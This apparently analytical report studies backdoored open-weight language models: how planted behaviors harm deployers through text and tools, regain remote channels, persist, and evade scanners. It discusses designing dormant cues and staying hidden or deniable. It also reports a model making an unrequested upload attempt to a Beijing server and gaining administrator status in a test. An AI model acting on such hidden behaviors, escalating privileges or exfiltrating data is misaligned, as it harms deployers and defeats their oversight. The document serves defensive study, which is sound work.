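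The author would find out when some kinds of advice had worked. For example, if the model recommended a supplier the author owned, the author would learn from the orders who had followed the advice.

Analysis is harder to check, because people often ask for it to avoid reading the original material. The demonstration model in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* rated every email from one domain as safe, even malicious ones. If an employee trusts that rating and opens a harmful attachment, the model has helped the attacker without writing anything harmful.

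This attack also avoids much of the difficulty of choosing victims in advance. The author supplies the cue in the email and decides who receives it. They don't need to know which companies run the model, because they can send the same email to a thousand companies and see which ones respond.

Bad analysis can also weaken code review. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes how a tampered model might write a harmless-sounding summary of unsafe code when the code contains a cue. Such attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in the paper's experiments. A reviewer with many changes to approve might read only the summaries and miss the unsafe code.

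The trials by Oh and Ryu tested whether people accept code, so they don't measure how often people would follow planted advice or trust a planted analysis. A company can at least check an analysis against a sample of the original emails. But if an analyst reads 50 emails chosen at random and only one in 10,000 comes from the author, the chance of seeing one of the author's emails is about 0.5%.

### What planted errors add to ordinary ones

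People who use language models already have to check for mistakes, and as far as anyone knows, ordinary errors are far more common than planted ones. Careful review, hostile test input and security scans can catch both. If a planted behavior only makes scattered mistakes slightly more common, a company probably doesn't need different checks, though it may need more of them.

Errors are harder to detect when they target one victim. If a model often gets encryption wrong for everyone, thousands of users will run into the problem and some will report it. If it does so only for one hospital group, other users' good experience with the model will mislead that group about its own risk. CrowdStrike's and AISLE's results suggest that the customer or the codebase can affect what a model writes, so its average score on a security test may not apply to a particular deployer.

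Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer is a common precaution, but it also fails when the errors always take the same form. Suppose a clean model gets a security detail wrong 10% of the time, at random. Taking the majority of three answers lowers the error rate to 2.8%. But a model with a reliable planted behavior gives the same wrong answer all three times if the prompt contains the cue.

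The author can also reuse the same attack on every product that contains the flaw. In the database task, developers without an AI tool wrote just as many vulnerable programs, but an attacker would have had to study each one. The researchers already knew what to look for in the programs written with the tool.

Repetition also helps defenders. If reviewers miss a flaw 81% of the time and the model repeats it in 20 separate changes, the chance that they miss all 20 is about 1.5%, assuming independent reviews. But a reviewer who finds one copy will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, fix it and move on. A company that records such flaws could notice when the same one turns up in unrelated work. It could then search for the flaw in everything the model has written, and give the same tasks to another developer's model to see whether the flaw appears there too.

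## Harm through granted tools, and whether they restore a remote channel

When a model has tools, its output can do damage before anyone reads it. The tools it is given determine what a planted behavior can affect, and some also provide a way to contact whoever planted it.

An insurance company might download one model and use it for four jobs. In the claims office, the model summarizes claims for employees and has no tools. On an isolated machine, an agent running the same weights sorts old claims that someone has copied into a folder. Another agent works across the company's internal network, looking up customers and preparing payments. A third agent searches the web for repair prices and emails garages.

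| Deployment | What a planted behavior could damage | Can data leave? | Can new instructions arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Decisions by people who trust the text | Only if a person or product takes the text out | Only in text that someone puts into the prompt |
| Tools on isolated files | The above, plus any file the agent can alter or delete | Only in files that someone later exports | Only in files that someone copies in |
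| Tools across an internal network | The above, plus customer records, payments and other machines | Not directly, but the agent may move data to a system that has outside contact | Yes, if outsiders can write something the agent reads, such as a claim form |
| Tools with internet access | The above, plus outsiders' systems and the company's dealings with them | Yes, during the task | Yes, in web pages, downloads and replies |

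All four jobs use the same weights, so whether the author has a remote channel depends on the deployment. If an administrator later gives the payments agent a web search tool, the author may gain contact with the model even though nobody has retrained it.

An author can design a hidden behavior to use tools that a deployer adds later. Rescorla explains that tools come with their own documentation, so a deployer can add one without adapting the model. The author therefore doesn't need to know which email program a victim uses. The list of tools is also part of the prompt, so it can serve as a cue. A behavior could stay dormant until an email tool appears on the list, and a company that tested the model without tools and connected them afterwards would miss it.

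The boundaries between the rows are also less firm than they look. An agent on an internal network might save data to a folder that feeds the company's public website, or write it into a customer's file that another program uses to send out a letter. In Rescorla's example of software that transcribes medical visits, the transcription company receives the patient's data even if it runs its model locally, and the maker of the records system receives it too. The data reaches both companies through the product's normal operation, without any attack.

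### Outbound and inbound contact

A remote channel carries data out and instructions in, and a tool may allow only one of these.

An agent can contact the outside world through tools that few people think of as internet access. Rescorla describes a simple agent that books meetings with two tools, one that checks when people are free and one that sends invitations. Invitations can include text, so if the agent can send them to any address, it can send out whatever it has read. Kaplan's small-model demonstration used an email tool in a similar way.

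Inbound contact works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Markers separate the two, but Rescorla says they are not enough to prevent confusion, so a web page or an email can contain text that the model treats as an instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, works on models that nobody has tampered with. In 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 scientific papers telling any AI reviewer to be positive.

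Someone who has planted a behavior in a model has an advantage over an ordinary prompt injector. A clean model may ignore hidden text, and its maker may have trained it to, but the behavior's author can train a model to respond to a particular cue. If the planted behavior is to obey whatever follows the cue, the author can put off most decisions until after release.

The table shows how much of command and control each direction restores by itself.

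| Function | Outbound contact only | Inbound contact only |
|---|---|---|
| Report the victim's identity | Restored, if the prompt or a tool reveals it | Lost |
| Select targets | Lost: the author learns who the victims are but can't direct the agent | Restored in part: the author can choose who receives the text |
| Send instructions | Lost | Restored, but the author can't tell whether they arrived |
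| Update the implant | Lost | Restored in part: new text can change what the agent does, but not its weights |
| Carry data out | Restored | Lost |
| Withdraw | Lost | Restored in part: the text has to reach every copy the author wants to stop |

Many tools can both send and receive data, even when their names suggest only one. An agent with a tool for reading web pages can send data out by writing it into the addresses it requests. The SolarWinds implant similarly put its victims' names into the domain names it looked up, and the replies controlled what it did next. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't prevent this, because the agent makes the request and the instructions arrive in the reply.

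Some agents have truly one-way access. An agent might read incoming mail but be unable to send mail or open links, so its author could give it orders but never learn the results. Another agent might file reports with a regulator but read nothing from outside. Data could then leave, but the author couldn't direct the agent and would receive the data only by getting hold of the reports.

Even when an agent can both send data and receive instructions, it is an awkward substitute for an implant, which can run all day and check for orders every hour. A model usually runs only when someone gives it a task, and it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the deployer stores it. An author who wanted a second file might have to wait until an employee started another task that involved the web.

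An agent that can both download and run programs removes this difficulty. The planted behavior needs to succeed only once, by installing a conventional implant. The implant then provides all six functions without the model, and replacing the model afterwards would not remove it. The November campaign worked this way, using hidden template instructions to make agents download and run a script, though the instructions were not in the weights.

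A planted behavior may also need no contact to do damage with tools. An agent with permission to delete records can delete them immediately. The coding models that Mada altered needed only the ability to change code. An agent could use permissions the company had given it to slightly lower the figures in a claims database, which is roughly what fast16 did to engineering calculations.

### Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

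In October 2026 a self-hosted model tried to contact a server in its maker's country without being asked. Cohere, a Canadian company that makes its own models, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) dates the incident to Friday, October 23. Cohere published its account the following Monday.

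The task came from CTI-REALM, which Cohere describes as Microsoft's benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). The model had to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. Instead, it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked.

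The model's request did not reach the foreign server because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. Cohere wrote that on a laptop or server with normal access, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* reports that just before the attempt, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

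When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model produced a correct detection rule. Attempts made up fewer than one in 100,000 actions across Cohere's tests, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Cohere estimated that, at that rate, a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 attempts a week. A small company whose agents took 10,000 actions a year would probably have none, since the chance of an attempt that year would be at most about 10%.

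These estimates assume that ordinary work resembles Cohere's tests, and it may not. The task was about file transfers, which might have made file-transfer commands more likely. The rate is also uncertain if it is based on very few events. For example, if Cohere saw one attempt in 150,000 actions (an invented total), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 27,000 and one in 6 million.

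Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that Cohere then looked for what had set off the attempt by giving the model the start of its own command and collecting hundreds of completions. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach an internal address from which servers on the large American clouds fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials, although its test environment contained none.

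In a further test, Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions that contained a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share that named a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba service for passing on files.

Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model toward the behavior. This is a fair objection to these percentages, which describe what the model does after it has begun a network command. A command that downloads a file needs an address, so a model that supplies one is only finishing the command. An agent writing a detection rule should rarely begin such a command, so the percentages can't be read as the chance that the model will contact Alibaba in ordinary use. But Cohere says the original attempt happened without this steering, and the objection doesn't address that attempt.

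After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces of its tests and a script for reproducing them. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that one early skeptic who read the traces found strong evidence that the model could invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

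Cohere could gain from the story because it sells models to governments and businesses as a "sovereign AI" provider, and Qwen is a free competitor. Cohere has also announced that it will acquire AISLE, the security company where Mada did his work on planted behaviors in coding models. Two of the most striking recent results about open-weight models therefore come from companies that are about to merge. These commercial interests are a reason for outsiders to repeat the test, and the published traces at least let them try.

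#### Training residue or deliberate design

Cohere says it can't tell whether the behavior is a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate way to call home. Alibaba was not immediately available for comment when Reuters asked.

Outside researchers mostly favor the first explanation. To teach a model to act as an agent, developers place it in thousands of simulated working environments and reward it for finishing tasks. According to the Indian Express, the researchers reason that if those environments routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model would learn to save files there by default. The model's check that the upload had worked fits this explanation well, because a model rewarded for successful uploads would likely learn to check them. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that his company had seen odd behavior in its own models, including creative attempts to break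 out of their test environments.

If someone designed the behavior to steal data, they designed it badly. It sent a test string instead of anything valuable, in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, to an address that would immediately draw suspicion to Alibaba. In experiments, a working cue usually triggers a hidden behavior almost every time, but Cohere saw nothing unusual when it repeated the same prompt.

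That doesn't rule out design. A test string could be a way to check the connection before sending anything important. A behavior meant for some other situation could also have misfired. The repeated run counts against this, but not decisively, since the model's own commands and their results also enter the prompt and may differ from run to run.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

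- **The storage address.** If the model invents a different address each time, and many of them don't exist, it is probably imitating its training. A planted destination has to be right to the last character, or the data goes nowhere. It would also help to know who controls the account in Beijing and whether it accepts uploads from strangers.
- **The data sent.** Testers could put fake secrets next to worthless files. A behavior designed for theft should prefer the secrets, while a leftover habit would probably keep sending test strings.
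- **The conditions.** If some name or topic raised the rate from one in 100,000 to one in two, a few dozen runs would show it, and that would look much more like a cue. A cue that merely doubled the rate would be very hard to find, because even a million runs under each condition would produce only about ten or twenty attempts.
- **Other models.** If American models in the same test environment tried to reach American cloud storage about as often, training residue would be the obvious explanation for both.
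- **Alibaba's records.** Records showing that the training environments used this storage address would nearly settle the matter, provided outsiders could check them.

According to The Vanguard USA, Cohere's post says that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can say which explanation is right. Outsiders can't be certain, but they could run most of these tests, and the results could greatly change how likely each explanation is.

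On the public evidence, training residue is much more likely. The test still matters for self-hosting because it shows that a model on someone else's machine can produce a request to its maker's country without any user asking for it. A planted behavior could use the same route. But nobody has shown that anyone trained this behavior into the model on purpose, or that a cue triggers it.

The cause makes little immediate difference to a company that runs the model. A leftover habit of saving files to a server in Beijing could expose a confidential file just as deliberate spying could, if the model ever sent a real file instead of a test string.

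### Blocking outbound access

Cohere's test environment stopped the upload without anyone having to recognize it as suspicious. This is the main advantage of blocking outbound access by default, which limits a machine to contacting addresses on an approved list. The deployer doesn't need to know whether a hidden behavior exists, what cue triggers it or where it would send data. If the block holds, the behavior can't identify its victim to its author, send files out or fetch instructions from the author's server.

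Deciding which addresses to approve is difficult. A coding agent may need to download software packages, and a research agent may be useless without the web. Approving an address also allows whatever people can do there. A company might allow a cloud storage service because its own files are on it, but anyone can rent space on the same service. If the filter checks only the name of the service, it can't distinguish the company's storage from an attacker's. Filters can also check the account, but someone has to set that up for every service.

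Leaving the block off some machines has the same effect as a bad list. If a service missed 1% of its machines, about one attempt would get through each week at Cohere's upper estimate of 100 attempts a week. Even specialists make such mistakes. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

Blocking outbound access also doesn't stop inbound text that arrives by another route. The insurance company's agent still reads claim forms, and anyone can submit a claim. An author could submit one to trigger the behavior on a chosen day, but could not see the result.

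An agent cut off from the internet can still do damage inside the network. It can delete records, corrupt a database or write a flaw into software that the company later ships. It may also be able to obtain access keys, since a cloud server gets them from an internal address, which a rule that only blocks the internet might not cover. With those keys, the agent might reach other machines and data in the same cloud account.

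### Limiting permissions

Permission limits reduce that internal damage, because an agent can't delete a record that its account can only read. The limits have to be enforced outside the model, because a planted behavior can ignore an instruction in the prompt not to touch certain files. Even enforced limits may fail. In another of Cohere's offline tests, which Constantin describes, the Qwen model tried to create a temporary disk in memory without administrator rights. When the system blocked this, the model used a Linux trick to gain a form of administrator status. Nothing about this suggests a planted behavior, but it shows why a deployer should test what an agent can do instead of relying on its assigned permissions.

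Small permissions can also add up to a large loss. Suppose the payments agent can approve claims of up to $500 without asking anyone, and handles 200 a day. Despite the limit on each payment, a hidden behavior that approved false claims could pay out $100,000 in a day. A daily limit of $5,000 would contain the loss better, though it would delay honest claims on busy days. Making the agent work on copies of files helps too, since someone can throw away a damaged copy.

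Another approach is to divide the work between agents. One reads confidential claims and has no outside contact, while another searches the web and never sees a claim. This separation works only if nothing passes between them. If the claims agent writes the web agent's search requests, it can include a customer's details in them. And if both agents run the same weights, both contain the same planted behavior, so the web agent can't be relied on to notice the leak.

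Permission limits help least when the harm lies in the judgment the company asked the model to make. Rescorla points out that restricting a compromised model can stop it from taking harmful actions but can't stop it from giving a bad paper a good review. Similarly, even if the insurance company blocks its agent from paying claims, the agent can still recommend paying the wrong one.

### Logging actions

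Logging can show the deployer what a planted behavior did, though it doesn't stop anything by itself. Kaplan argues that defenders should watch for a gap between what the user asked for and what the agent did, since even a well-hidden behavior becomes visible when the agent carries it out. The Cohere case supports him, because the user asked for a detection rule and the agent tried to upload a string to Beijing. Someone comparing the request with the action could spot that mismatch without knowing anything about the weights.

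In the same case, the model had written that it would use no tools, so a monitor that read only its reasoning might have passed the action as harmless. The surrounding software therefore has to record the tool requests themselves and store them where the agent can't change them, because a log on a machine that the agent administers is of very little use after a serious attack.

Someone also has to find the bad actions among the ordinary ones. Suppose a service takes 10 million actions a week, and 100 of them are attempts to contact an unapproved server. A monitor that caught all 100 but also flagged 0.1% of the ordinary actions would raise about 10,100 alarms, and only about 1% of them would be real. A simple rule, such as an alarm for every request to an unapproved address, would probably do better than a general search for strange behavior. The rule works best alongside a block on outbound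 access, because the alarm then arrives before any data has left.

After an attack, a good log lets the company see which files an agent changed and restore them from backups. It can also show which customers' details were leaked, but the company can't undo the leak. A log helps least with harm done through permitted work. If the payments agent approved slightly too many claims from one garage, the log would record each payment accurately, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

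## Lasting and staying hidden without updates

If a planted behavior made the insurance company's payments agent approve false claims, its author might never find out unless some of the money reached them. They wouldn't know that the company had redesigned its claim forms in March and dropped the words that triggered the behavior, or that an auditor had begun asking about one garage. The operators of a conventional implant can watch for such changes, repair the implant and delete it once they have what they want, as the SolarWinds intruders did. The author of a planted behavior has to get everything right before release, even though users will keep changing the model afterward.

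| What the deployer does | Likely effect on a planted behavior |
|---|---|
| Adds or rewrites a system prompt | Leaves it in the weights, but may add or remove the cue |
| Compresses the weights | Usually leaves it intact |
| Fine-tunes the model on its own examples | May leave, weaken or erase it |
| Replaces the model | Ends it, unless the new model contains it too |

A system prompt can't delete anything from the weights. An instruction to write secure code might make a planted flaw rarer if whoever planted it didn't prepare for such instructions, but the next edit to the prompt could undo that.

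Compression rounds each weight to fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It is designed to keep the model's answers almost unchanged, so a firmly learned behavior will probably survive. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can also produce a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once compressed. Deployers should therefore test the compressed version they run.

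### Retraining without knowing the cue

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples the deployer chooses, such as an insurer's past letters to customers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on them. If the cue never appears in those examples, the harmful response never registers as an error, so fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model out of it. The behavior weakens only if weight changes made for other reasons happen to disrupt it.

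The *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, mentioned earlier for their date cue, became well known because the hidden behavior outlasted safety training. Hubinger and colleagues tried fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behavior and trains the model on them. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognize their cue more exactly instead of removing the behavior. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the insecure-code behavior stayed active through reinforcement learning and became slightly more frequent in one setup. Hubinger and colleagues thought the increase might be due to chance or to the model becoming more capable.

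*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal calculations instead of searching for prompts. In the models its developers tested, this training removed hidden behaviors more effectively than earlier methods, without knowledge of the cue.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy in which the defender plants a second behavior with a known cue, then trains the model to ignore that cue, hoping that the unknown behavior disappears too. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. The original behaviors included transferring money and emailing an outsider, and the cues included place names, languages and a range of network addresses. In testing, the cues triggered the behaviors almost every time, and the behaviors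 never occurred without them.

Planting the second behavior alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the first behavior survived fully or partly, or its cue began to trigger the second behavior instead. Huang and colleagues then trained the model to ignore the second cue, using two versions of this training, and eliminated most of the first behaviors that remained. The better version reduced the first behavior's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the other did so in 14 of 18. When they had first planted two to four behaviors together, planting another erased only about 36% of them, but training the model to ignore the new cue still removed 19 of 21.

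These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and from planted behaviors that nobody had designed to resist the treatment. Someone planting a behavior could prepare for it, and Huang and colleagues cite work by Cui and others, also from 2026, on backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning. Huang's team also found traces of the original cue in the model's intermediate layers after the harmful response had gone, so it is unclear whether later training could bring the response back.

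Huang's team could measure how well the procedure worked because they had planted the original behavior themselves. A deployer who followed the same procedure on a downloaded model could not confirm that it had worked, or that there had been anything to remove.

### Removing a behavior that everyone can see

DeepSeek-R1's censorship was much easier to remove. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1. Perplexity's experts had listed about 300 topics that the original censored, and the company trained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity reported that the new version answered questions on these topics and reasoned about as well as before.

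Even this success may have been fragile. Later in 2025, Rager and colleagues were unable to make one of Perplexity's retrained models give censored answers, but a compressed copy of the same model gave answers that followed the Chinese government's line. They knew to check because the original behavior was public knowledge.

Without that knowledge, a deployer doesn't know which prompts to train on. A typical small model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows 125 trillion (50,000³) possible three-token cues. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about four years, and the deployer would still have to recognize the harmful response when it appeared. A topic is easier to guess than an arbitrary phrase, and a company can start with its own name, as described earlier, but each failed guess rules out very little.

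### The next release as an update

Replacing a model limits how long a planted behavior has to work. Suppose a target's work creates a useful opportunity for the behavior once every two years on average, and the target replaces the model after six months. The chance of at least one opportunity in those six months is 1 − *e*^(−0.25), or about 22%. If the maker's next three releases contain the same behavior and the target uses each for six months, the chance over the two years rises to 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 63%.

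A model's maker can use new releases as slow updates to a hidden behavior. It can change the cue, add a response or remove the behavior, perhaps after reading code its users have published or news about a company it wants to harm. But every customer gets the same file, and the intended victim may skip a release or switch to a competitor. A stranger who altered and republished someone else's model is less able to send updates this way, because deployers have little reason to return to them for the next version.

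Updating an open-weight model doesn't remove the old version either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it has no reliable way to stop people using the copies they already have. Someone who regretted planting a behavior in such a model could release a clean successor but couldn't make everyone switch to it.

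The behavior might also persist in other people's products after the original model is no longer used. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. Semgrep asks how anyone would recognize a behavior that a model inherited from something earlier in its lineage. Whether the behavior survives depends on the retraining at each stage, which the behavior's author does not control.

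### Scanning a model before use

A deployer that owns the weights can look for a planted behavior more easily, because it can examine internal calculations that a hosted model's customers never see. In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner that uses this access. The scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, which may include the examples used to plant the behavior. It then picks out suspicious strings and tests how the model reacts to each. A real cue tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. Incomplete versions of a cue often trigger the behavior too, which makes the search easier.

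Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (weights). According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 tampered models, missing about 12%, and raised no false alarms. The lack of false alarms is stronger evidence if the test included many clean models. With only ten, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about an 11% chance of raising no false alarms.

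Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has more trouble with behaviors whose output varies, such as writing insecure code. This is a serious gap because an author who can't contact the model has good reason to choose such a behavior. The scanner may also miss cues that are topics. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose cue was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 samples from the model without a prompt to test the idea that a model will leak its cue. Only one sample was related to the hidden behavior, and it would not have set the behavior off. The test covered only one step of Microsoft's scanner, on one model.

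*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method from November 2026 for finding part of a backdoor's cue without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect and calculates which token the difference affects most. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly, so the method compares the result with those for several clean models fine-tuned from the same original. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the token it ranked first out of the whole vocabulary was part of the cue. A related test for whether a model had any backdoor wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but none after an adjustment for differences in training.

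Attackers who knew how the method worked could defeat it. It failed on all 16 models produced by one such attack and all eight produced by another, and the second attack left the backdoor just as strong and as well hidden. The largest model in the study had half a billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the method works on the much larger models that companies use for coding.

The method also needs a trusted version of the model from before the suspect training. A deployer can often download the maker's original, so the method is a promising way to check a copy that a stranger has altered. If the maker planted the behavior, the public may have no clean version to subtract.

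False alarms can make a scanner useless even if it catches every backdoor. In an early test by Tanveer, a scanner flagged all three tampered models but also all five clean ones, so a company relying on it would have had no model left to use.

### What the TrojAI program found

The most extensive work on detection came from TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes competitions in which research teams submitted detectors and the organizers ran them on models the teams had never seen. Detectors that looked for statistical oddities in the weights were fast but did much worse on large models. Those that worked backward to reconstruct the cue needed more computing power but were arguably the most successful.

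An author who can't repair a hidden behavior could have a reason to plant one that works only some of the time. Daily use would still give it many chances to work, and a scanner may be less likely to find it. The organizers of the program's language-model competition required every planted behavior to work more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors separated those tampered models from the clean ones perfectly. Reese and colleagues then ran the detectors on 12 models with weaker behaviors, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. However, 12 models is a small sample, and weaker behaviors made much less difference in an earlier competition with question-answering models.

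Deployers can also look for signs of the behavior while the model is running. TrojAI researchers trained simple detectors on a model's internal signals, and the detectors could usually identify an active backdoor by about the fourth of 32 layers. Lasnier and colleagues similarly found that models detected the Latin cue within the first quarter of their layers. But the TrojAI researchers trained their detectors on prompts that contained the backdoor's cue, which a deployer wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment on sleeper agents in which such detectors worked very well without those prompts. It also warns that they might fail on a different family of models, or if whoever planted the behavior had trained it to avoid them.

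Lasnier and colleagues warn that a search for unusual internal activity might miss the Latin cue, because it works through the model's normal language components. Removing those components could also damage the model's ordinary work. Reese and colleagues say that removal without such damage is an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is completely clean.

TrojAI tested no agents and no language models with more than about seven billion parameters. Its final report calls large language models "a security crisis", partly because a cue can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

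### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Some backdoors provably evade every practical detector, at least in simpler kinds of model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two ways to construct a backdoor. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

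The first method can add such a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It relies on digital signatures, which a key holder can produce easily and others can't forge. Someone who can only submit applications and see the decisions has no feasible way to find even one application that the altered and original models would decide differently. This guarantee doesn't cover an inspector who looks inside the model. The backdoor can also survive further training.

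Even an inspector who has all the weights and the training data cannot detect the second construction. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features (a way of transforming data with randomly chosen waves) and the other a network with a single hidden layer. Both depend on random numbers chosen at the start, which the attacker replaces with numbers that only look random. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Cryptographers routinely make assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these backdoors can be made to survive further training.

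Neither proof settles the question for large language models. The second construction doesn't cover their many layers and long training, and an inspector with the weights can look for more than the first construction hides. The attacker also has to use the key to alter the input. A dishonest loan applicant or someone sending a claim form to an insurance company can do that, but an author who wants a model to recognize a hospital's code by itself can't, because the hospital's programmers write the prompts.

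In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor directly into a language model's weights, and no one without the key could feasibly trigger it. Most known attacks on language models instead train the behavior in through examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method can't give an attacker the same protection.

To plant a behavior this way, the author trains the model on some prompts that should set it off and others that shouldn't, and the model learns to tell them apart. A defender with just as many labeled prompts can run the same training process to get a model that recognizes the cue. If the planted behavior fails to appear on a fraction *ε*₁ of prompts with the cue and appears on a fraction *ε*₀ of the others, the defender's total error will be no greater than the larger of the two. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn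 is therefore also too hard for the author to plant. In Kaneko's experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and both failed when it was hard.

Kaneko excludes attackers who write the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did. The defender also needs examples of prompts that contain the cue, which a company lacks when it first downloads a model. The result will therefore probably be more useful to investigators after an attack, when the victims' records may contain enough activations to learn from.

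### How long a behavior stays secret

Every activation, whether it hits a target or misfires, gives someone a chance to notice. Suppose that each time, someone investigates and recognizes the hidden behavior with probability *q*. If the activations are independent, the chance that the behavior is still secret after *n* of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* = 0.1%, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 activations.

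| Activations | Still secret if *q* = 0.01% | Still secret if *q* = 0.1% | Still secret if *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 37% | Less than 0.01% | Practically zero |

The author has to guess *q* before release and can't correct the guess. Suppose there is an even chance that investigators would recognize 0.2% of activations or that they would recognize none, because the harm looks like an ordinary mistake. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of secrecy after 1,000 activations is now about 57%. An operator with a remote channel could start with a few victims, see whether anyone noticed and then decide whether to continue.

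An author who needs only one success may not mind if the behavior is eventually discovered. If each activation has a 1% chance of achieving the author's aim and a 0.1% chance of exposing the behavior, success comes before exposure about 91% of the time. The behavior would then continue in every other copy, where it could no longer help the author but could still be discovered. If prompts state the date, an author could train the behavior to stop after a certain day, but the evidence would remain in the weights.

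That evidence lasts unusually long. A maker that serves a model from its own computers can quietly restore the normal version, leaving outsiders with only saved conversations, but once thousands of people have downloaded the same weights, nobody can alter every copy. A researcher who finds the cue can publish it, and anyone with the model can confirm the claim in minutes. People can also examine old weights with methods that don't exist yet. Researchers published their analysis of the fast16 implant in 2026, 21 years after its creation, and a popular model will be much easier to find after that long than an obscure piece of malware was.

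One discovery can therefore be enough to warn every user, but it doesn't remove the behavior from their copies. Casper and colleagues point out that it is hard to know where people use open-weight models, and some companies may not realize that a product they bought contains one. Until those companies replace the model, anyone who has read the warning can try the cue on their products.

### Rare use and deniability

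An author who wants to keep the behavior secret can choose a very rare cue. If a behavior meant for one company activates only ten times in the model's life, it has a 99% chance of staying secret when *q* is 0.1%, according to the table. Researchers can still scan the weights, and how many try depends on the model's popularity, not on how often the behavior activates.

Even if defenders find a suspicious behavior, they may not be able to show that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues found that clean models develop "natural" Trojans when they learn a false shortcut from their training data. A model that has mostly seen cows in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that just like a planted cue. CrowdStrike's findings on R1 and Cohere's on Qwen could both have innocent explanations of this general kind. Semgrep adds that developers deliberately train models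 to refuse some requests, so a behavior that one country considers poisoning may be one that another country considers good.

How easily an author can deny intent depends on what the behavior does. The author would find it very hard to give an innocent explanation for a model that sends money to one particular account whenever it sees an odd phrase. A slight increase in security flaws for certain customers has several plausible explanations, but it also gives the author much less control over the result.

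Clear proof that someone planted a behavior might not identify who did it. Semgrep cites research in which a small number of poisoned documents in a model's training data was enough to create a backdoor, and larger models did not require more of them. A maker could therefore claim that it had unknowingly collected documents a stranger put on the web. Investigators could compare the maker's original release with a modified copy to see whether someone added the behavior after release. A deployer can switch to another model without knowing who was responsible, but a government that wanted to punish the maker would need better evidence.
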